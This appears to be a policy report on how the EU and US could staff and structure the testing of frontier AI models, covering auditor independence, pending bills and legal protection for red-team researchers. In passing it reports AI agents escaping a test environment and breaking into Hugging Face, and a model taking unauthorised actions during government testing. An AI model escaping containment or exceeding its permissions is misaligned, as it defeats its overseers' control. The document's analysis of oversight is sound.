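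National authorities in the EU are further behind. Member states had to name theirs by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. These authorities have little to do with testing frontier models, but they supervise most of the smaller services that have to mark their content. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries worldwide from public documents. Most had made good progress on institutions but were weaker at evaluating AI and verifying compliance, and fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. This is unsurprising, because a government can create an authority by decree but needs time to recruit engineers.

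### A rough estimate of the staff required

Suppose 15 developers must test their models and each releases four major models a year. A full retest takes five experts 20 business days, or 20 expert weeks in total, and each official has 40 productive weeks a year. The 20 business days come from the EU's Code of Practice, which gives that as enough time for most evaluations. The other figures are guesses, meant only to give a sense of scale.

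| Task | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Find duty-holders and watch the market | Permanent team | 4 |
| Read reports and question developers | 60 releases × 4 weeks | 6 |
| Retest models | 60 releases × 20 weeks | 30 |
| Design and update tests | Permanent team | 10 |
| Investigate incidents | 5 a year × 32 weeks | 4 |
| Pursue cases | 3 open at a time × 6 people | 18 |
| Management, security and support | A quarter of the above | 18 |
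| **Total** | | **90** |

The length of a retest is the least certain assumption. SecureBio needed nearly three weeks to test for biological misuse alone, and the EU's rules cover several other risks. The total also depends on whether the authority retests every release or only a sample.

| Expert weeks per retest | Staff if it retests every release | Staff if it retests one in four |
|---|---|---|
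| 10 | 71 | 57 |
| 20 | 90 | 62 |
| 40 | 128 | 71 |

If each retest takes 20 weeks, using sampling to drop three-quarters of the retests cuts the staff needed by less than a third, because officials still have to read every report, investigate incidents and pursue cases. Sampling saves more when retests take longer, so an authority short of people can examine a few models thoroughly with about as many staff as it would need to examine all of them superficially.

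Sampling also weakens deterrence. If a company saves $300 million by skipping its tests, a maximum fine of $1.5 billion deters it only if the chance of being fined is above 20%. To reach 20% while retesting one release in four, officials would have to impose the maximum fine after 80% of their retests of badly tested models. That is optimistic, given how hard it is to prove that a test was poor.

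If officials retest exactly one release per developer each year, a company retested in January knows that it won't be retested again until the next year. If each release instead has a separate one-in-four chance of being retested, a company that makes four releases a year and tests them all badly has a 68% chance of at least one retest (1 − 0.75^4), and it can never rule out another. It makes sense to raise the chance for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, or that staff have complained about.

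Staffing based on an annual average may also be too low in busy months. If ten of the 60 releases arrive together, retesting all of them within four weeks takes 50 testers, but the estimate allows for only 30. An enforcer that retests only a sample could select fewer releases that month, but developers might then learn to release when everyone else does.

The EU has 71 people in the two units, but the compliance unit also deals with banned uses of AI, labelling and other duties. If two-thirds of the 71 work on the most capable models, the EU has about 47 people for this work, too few even for sampling. With 40 more posts and the same share, it would have 74 by the end of 2027, enough for sampling at 20 weeks per retest but too few for retesting everything.

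According to AI Founders, eight think tanks and dozens of experts have written to the Commission asking it to raise its capacity to 160 people by 2030. They presumably mean the enforcement team, since the whole Office already has more than 140. On these assumptions, 160 people could spend 40 expert weeks retesting each release if at least 128 of them worked on frontier models. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints until the team grows, which seems right.

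Funding shouldn't be the obstacle. At $250,000 each, 90 staff would cost $22.5 million a year, or $1.5 million per developer if the authority charges developers for its costs, as New York's new office will. Doubling every salary to compete with the companies would raise that to only $3 million per developer. But the Commission hires on fixed pay scales, so it can't simply outbid a developer for a good tester even when it has the money.

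Checking content marks takes far fewer people. If an inspector needs one day a month for each of 50 image generators, two or three full-time staff can cover them all. A shared European laboratory would save 27 countries from each building the same tools. The staffing needed to trace agents is much less predictable, because it depends on how many break-ins happen and who kept records. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already supports the Commission, and Pisonero Hernández notes that Anthropic has offered it access to its Mythos model.

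### Will AI ease the shortage?

AI can already do some of this work. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, and no public authority could hire enough people to read that many. AI can also generate thousands of attacks, and a successful attack is often easy to confirm. If such tools cut a full retest from 20 expert weeks to 10, an authority that retests everything would need 71 people instead of 90.

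But developers use the same tools to build models faster. If the number of releases doubles to 120 while the time per retest halves, the retesting team stays at 30. Unless AI also speeds up reading the reports, that work takes 12 people instead of six, and the authority's total staff rises from 90 to about 98.

An authority that samples has the same problem. If it kept doing 15 retests a year, each of the 120 releases would have only a 12.5% chance of being retested, too low to deter the company in the example even if every bad test led to a fine. But a developer that releases eight models a year gains less from rushing any one of them, so skipping tests might save it less per release. It is hard to say whether the saving would shrink enough for a 12.5% chance to deter it.

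Some of the work won't speed up much. The Commission has to give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, however quickly it wrote the findings. Someone also has to check the AI's conclusions, as METR had to at OpenAI, and a company's lawyers would ask who had verified a finding.

The Commission may also be slow to adopt the tools, which developers are already using. A group of outside advisers on its civil service recommended appointing AI officers by mid-2027 and running trials in two or three departments by the end of that year. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reports their view that efficiency gains depend on administrative change.

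The enforcer would also have to decide whose AI its officials should use. If it relied on Claude to search Anthropic's logs, it would be trusting the product it was inspecting. It could instead have models from several companies check the same evidence, or run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did in July.

AI will most likely make retests for misuse much cheaper and leave people with the parts that need judgement, such as deciding what an ambiguous result means. Faster releases will probably use up much of the saving. An authority would take a large risk if it planned to employ fewer people because of AI, but it could not read the evidence without using AI.

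### Who the testers answer to

CAISSI, part of the Commerce Department, shows what can happen to a testing body with little money and no legal protection. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

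The centre was already unsettled. In April it hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now runs the centre as well. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

According to Reuters, the White House said it had to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where officials decide AI policy because coordination with the Commerce Department was poor. This could help, since a tester whose warnings reach the president quickly may do more good than an independent one that everybody ignores. Some people quoted by ABC News also think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

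Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. If it controlled the tests, it could also exaggerate a flaw in the product of a company it disliked, and that danger deserves as much attention. This administration has barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models and has fallen out with the company over military use. Either danger would give a court or a customer less reason to believe a result, including an honest one.

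CAISSI can't fine anyone, so these worries are about its tests. But if Congress made testing compulsory, CAISSI would be the obvious body to check the work, and the evidence in an enforcement case would come from people who answer to politicians. Protecting the director from dismissal might not solve this, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a president can dismiss the sole head of an independent agency at will. A statutory duty to publish every result by a fixed date, with only dangerous details removed, may be more durable. The White House could still ignore this duty, but the public would see that a report was missing. The government does something similar with cars, crash-testing them and publishing the results.

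The EU's arrangement is steadier but also political. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the commissioners who decide on fines also negotiate over trade with Washington. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the commissioners had not yet decided whether to tighten regulation, given the possible downsides if other countries did not follow. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell joined several members of the European Parliament in urging the Commission to use its powers fully.

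Politicians may have good reasons not to fine a company, and in a democracy somebody elected should probably have a say in a decision that could start a trade dispute, but politicians shouldn't influence the testers' findings. The Commission could keep the findings separate from the decision on a penalty by first publishing the AI Office's technical findings, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. If the commissioners then chose to do nothing, they would have to explain why.

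## Who should carry out the tests?

The authority that enforces a testing mandate can leave the adversarial testing to others. Under the EU's AI Act, developers do most of the testing and officials check their records. A legislature could instead require developers to use independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government licenses to check developers, or it could have government staff do the testing. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed bills for both alternatives.

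### The case for each arrangement

People who favour developer testing argue that a company's own staff know the model best and can test it throughout training, when faults are easiest to fix. American drug regulation works this way. A drug company runs its own trials and sends individual patients' data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers can reanalyse it. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to hand over good records. But an AI developer in Europe or the United States can release a model while officials are still asking for its records.

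Supporters of licensed verifiers want testers who are independent of the developer and can hire staff and change methods faster than a government can. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that private auditors would end the reliance on companies "grading their own homework" without relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could get some of this work.

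Government testers don't depend on developers for business, and some of them can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory pre-release testing by the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading American developers. Government assessors might therefore be faster, as well as more independent, than a private profession that hardly exists yet. The institute also warns that a duty to undergo government testing binds developers only to the extent that the government can test their systems.

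### Three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI to consider in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. They differ most over who tests the models and what standard a model has to meet.

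| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Status | Discussion draft, 2 December | Introduced 3 December | Revision announced; the July version is in House committees |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
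| Standard | Binding safety standards set by the government | Conditions for a licence | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can stop a release | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE draft goes furthest, because government evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before it went on sale. A developer couldn't avoid the tests by keeping a model to itself, which would close much of the gap left by the AI Act's research exemption. But this might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Government testers would also need secure test environments, since a model took unauthorised actions during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

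The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim such as Hugging Face could then sue without waiting for an official to act. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require companies to set limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing AI research. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated research.

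Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. A developer with four major releases a year would release six models in that time. Until the testers were in place, the emergency power would also be hard to use well, because officials would have to rely on the developer or outsiders to tell them that a model was dangerous.

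The MONITOR Act would give the government the strongest position in a dispute because, as in China, any delay in approval would cost the developer money. Schiff's earlier argument for the idea was narrower. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for independent monitors inside the companies and said the law should require every company to have them.

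The FRONTIER Act began as part of a June draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have blocked state laws on AI development. Obernolte introduced the act on 23 July, and two House committees received it (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revision. Under the July version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers and minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). Verifiers would have less to check than government testers under the SAFE draft, because they could compare a developer only with the developer's own framework and those minimums.

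All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". A separate bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September would have overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute in those talks was who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

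None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

### How dangerous must a model be before the government can stop it?

A tester's finding matters only if the law lets someone act on it. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that sets a high threshold for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators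 would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

If an evaluator finds that a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, the developer's lawyers could argue that the risk isn't imminent because nobody knows of a novice who is trying to make one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. In June, the government used export law to take two Anthropic models off the market without publicly identifying a failed test.

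That episode is also a reason to limit the power. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. These checks would restrain a government that wanted to punish a company, but still let officials act on a dangerous capability before anyone plans to use it.

### Government testers inside the laboratory

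Hungary's proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading developers resembles the SAFE draft's plan for embedded evaluators, but the EU would find it harder to carry out. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models but does not provide for permanent on-site officials, so the EU would probably have to amend the Act or get each company's consent. The American government might also object to foreign officials working in the laboratories, most of which are in the United States.

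Testers cannot rely on access that depends on the developer's consent. Martino Lena writes that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but the company was free to make them and could reverse either one.

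Hungary's teams would also have no government standard to apply, because under the EU's Code of Practice each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. Embedded testers under the SAFE draft would have a government standard if the government managed to write one.

### What an audit could certify

A verifier could issue a certificate after a week with a finished product, or after months of reading internal records and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show customers and officials how much confidence an audit deserves.

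| Level | How far the auditor depends on the company | What the auditor could certify | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily | How a particular system performed, if the company's information is true | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Less, with more access to private information | Whether the company's safety practices as a whole support its claims | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
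| AAL-3 | Little, because auditors check most assumptions themselves | The same, across the full range of relevant systems and processes | No |
| AAL-4 | Hardly at all | That the company has not deceived the auditors about anything important | No |

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra looks like AAL-1. SecureBio could report how often each version refused dangerous requests, but it relied on OpenAI to supply the right versions. METR's November review of Anthropic, which drew on extensive internal data, was closer to AAL-2. Neither organisation could have ruled out that the developer was hiding something.

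An assurance level measures confidence in an audit's conclusion, not how safe the model is. An AAL-4 audit might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer had been honest and that nobody, including the developer, knew whether its model was misaligned. A law that requires "an audit" should specify both the assurance level and the standard that the model or the company must meet. Without a standard, a developer could comply with the law even if a thorough audit found serious problems.

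Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when one of them fails, such as when the developer updates the model. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, this would raise the question of whether the licence should lapse too. A sensible rule might allow minor updates on the basis of automated tests and require a new audit only when those tests show a material change.

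### When a company chooses and pays its auditor

The accord that six companies signed in September lets each of them hire its own auditor. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would similarly have required large developers to "retain" a licensed verifier, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A verifier has a reason to report favorably on a client if it expects to lose that client after a bad report.

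The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires many plants to have a certified private auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator every year, and each plant traditionally chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports a two-year randomised trial involving 473 plants, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan conducted with the regulator.

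About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
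- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors had made up their readings. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit.

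Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they too reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't chosen or paid them, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the false readings. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. But a licence clearly isn't enough to ensure honest reporting, because the auditors who reported false readings had one. The trial also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's draft bill, which would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. A developer that dislikes this year's report could still pay for it in full and hire someone else next year.

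### Inspecting the auditors

Listed companies in the United States pay their own financial auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors' work. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. The 2024 figure for the four largest firms was 20%.

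These rates overstate how often audits are deficient overall, since the board selects many audits for inspection because they look risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, financial auditors have had more than a century to develop their methods, and AI auditors are checking systems that are much less well understood. Without the board, nobody would know the rate of deficient audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

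Auditors have tried to game the inspections. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. An AI regulator would have to keep its own list secret, and perhaps choose which audits to inspect only after the verifiers had signed their reports.

A verifier can miss fraud if nobody requires it to examine the product, as happened with breast implants made by the French company PIP. In the EU, manufacturers of riskier medical devices choose and pay a private certifier that a national government has approved. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality system of PIP, which secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They never examined the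 implants or the company's purchase records, which might have revealed the industrial silicone. Government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received them.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law had not generally required certifiers of medical devices to make surprise visits, inspect the devices or read business records unless they had evidence of a problem. The EU has since made surprise visits compulsory. An AI verifier that sees only the model version and documents the developer prepares for it is in much the same position as TÜV, the certifier in that case. The law should require the verifier to examine original logs and test the model that customers use.

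### Could licensed verifiers work for AI?

The Gujarat reforms suggest how to improve the verifier bills. Developers would pay into a central fund, and the regulator would choose the verifier and set the fee. Government testers would then repeat a sample of the tests. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act instead had the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers were staying independent of the industry. An annual report would help Congress notice a problem, but would do little to stop a verifier from pleasing its client in the meantime.

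The regulator can calculate how many back-checks it needs with the same arithmetic that applies to developers' fines. Suppose reporting bad results honestly would cost a verifier $4 million in future profit, because the developer would switch to a rival, and a verifier caught filing a false report would lose a licence worth $20 million. To deter false reports, the chance of being caught must exceed 20% ($4 million divided by $20 million). If a back-check exposes only half of all false reports, officials have to repeat 40% of the tests. With 60 major releases a year, that is 24 retests, more than the 15 they would do if they dropped the verifiers and retested one release in four.

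If the regulator assigns the verifiers, they no longer lose future business by writing an unfavorable report, so the $4 million shrinks. If it falls to $1 million, officials need to repeat only 10% of the tests, or six a year. Assignment and back-checks therefore work much better together, and a law that let developers choose their verifiers would need far more public testers to keep the private ones honest.

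Checking a verifier's work is harder for AI than for pollution. Anyone with the right instrument can measure the particulates from a chimney, but two competent red teams may in good faith get different results from the same model. A regulator could therefore rarely revoke a verifier's licence over one discrepancy and would have to look for a pattern of overly favourable results. This is feasible for tests of misuse but much less so for tests of misalignment, where even the verifier and the developer may disagree about what the evidence means.

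Gujarat also had plenty of auditors to assign, whereas only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological misuse, and some of them already earn money from the developers. With three qualified verifiers and five developers, random assignment would send each verifier back to the same developer about one time in three, so a verifier could still expect the developer to return a favour later. A developer may also object to a particular verifier, for example one that has just hired a competitor's head of security. The regulator could allow objections for stated reasons, as courts do with jurors, without letting the developer pick the replacement.

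### The objections to government testing

Developers worry that their models would wait in a government queue while competitors released theirs. A legislature can limit the wait by setting a deadline. Under American merger law, companies can normally complete a large merger 30 days after notifying the government unless officials ask for more information. Funding more reviewers also helps. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees for this purpose, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

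Deadlines can also rush officials into mistakes. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, though the agency disputed some of their data. A deadline for AI tests should therefore allow an extension when testers need time to investigate a specific finding.

Secrecy is a harder problem than delay. Testing on the developer's own machines protects the model's weights, but the testers would still collect a library of attacks that work. Governments have lost such collections before. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Other hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. But private verifiers would need the same library, and most of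 them are less secure than an intelligence agency. Each additional verifier would also be another place it could be stolen from.

The troubles at the Commerce Department's testing centre in 2026 showed that political pressure is a danger, but verifiers would face it too. An administration that issues their licences can threaten to withdraw them, and a small company may be less able to resist than a civil servant with job protection. Fixed grounds for losing a licence and the right to appeal to a court would help verifiers for the same reason they would help developers.

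The shortage of experts is the strongest argument for using private testers. The government can't easily match developers' salaries, while private testers can charge enough to hire good people. But they would hire from the same small pool of specialists, so licensing them wouldn't add experts in the short run. The government would also still need its own experts to write the licensing rules and repeat the tests. New York City left audits of automated hiring tools to private auditors, and its officials missed most of the apparent problems in the audits they reviewed.

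### Dividing the tests by subject

Congress could assign different tests to different testers. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in which the standards agency NIST would set binding standards, and both the government and outside groups would test models continuously. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested that testing whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise. Outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

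It makes sense for governments to test whether models can help with weapons, and for private organisations to test for deception and escape. A private tester usually can't know which details of a weapon design are secret and dangerous, so it can't tell whether a model has revealed one. METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations have much of the published expertise on deception and escape. Cyberattacks fall between the two, since private security companies are good at finding flaws but governments know more about what hostile states can do.

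Developers should keep testing as well, because nobody else can test a model every day while it is still in training. Outsiders should mainly check the developer's results and look for problems it missed. A developer whose own tests repeatedly miss what outsiders find would need to explain why.

Who tests may also matter less than who sets the standards. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations insisted that the government, not the companies, set the safety standards. They also asked for compulsory, independent audits but did not insist that the government carry them out. The revised FRONTIER Act falls short of their demand on standards, however independent its verifiers turn out to be.

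### Protecting researchers nobody hired

Official testers sometimes miss what an outsider finds. Volkswagen's software fooled government emissions tests for years. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that its diesel cars polluted far more on ordinary roads than in laboratory tests. The researchers needed only the cars and portable equipment, and didn't need Volkswagen's permission.

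An outsider who tests a chatbot faces greater risk. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so the company may close the researcher's account. The company could also sue, or a prosecutor could bring charges, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. Few companies would want the publicity, but the possibility may still deter a doctoral student with no lawyer.

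The existing protections for researchers are incomplete. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the hacking law. This policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and a later administration can change it. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who test AI for bias and other faults, partly because it thought their main obstacles, such as having their accounts closed, lay outside copyright law.

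Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a broader proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith research that follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws. The promise about accounts matters because researchers without an account can't do the work, even if they are protected from lawsuits.

A criminal caught attacking a model could claim legal protection meant for researchers. Belgium has dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity. Since 2023 its law has protected people who look for flaws in computer systems without permission, but only if they intend no harm, do no more than they need to show the flaw, report it promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and don't publish it without the centre's agreement. A thief who keeps or sells what they find doesn't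 meet these conditions. Brundage and colleagues would similarly protect only researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, so that victims aren't left with no one to sue.

A rule for AI would need to address dangerous outputs as well. A researcher who gets a model to describe how to make a nerve agent has shown a flaw and now has the instructions. The law could require the researcher to send the transcript to the developer and the regulator, then delete their own copy. If the fault is less dangerous, such as a chatbot revealing customers' addresses, the researcher should be free to publish it once the company has had a reasonable time to fix it.

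Protecting researchers would also help enforce attribution duties. To check whether platforms label AI content, researchers may have to post unlabelled images or collect thousands of posts automatically, and many platforms' terms forbid both. An exemption for such audits would place little burden on the platforms.

A dated report to the regulator would also be useful evidence. The European Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a company that left a serious flaw in place for months after a researcher reported it would struggle to argue that the breach was neither.
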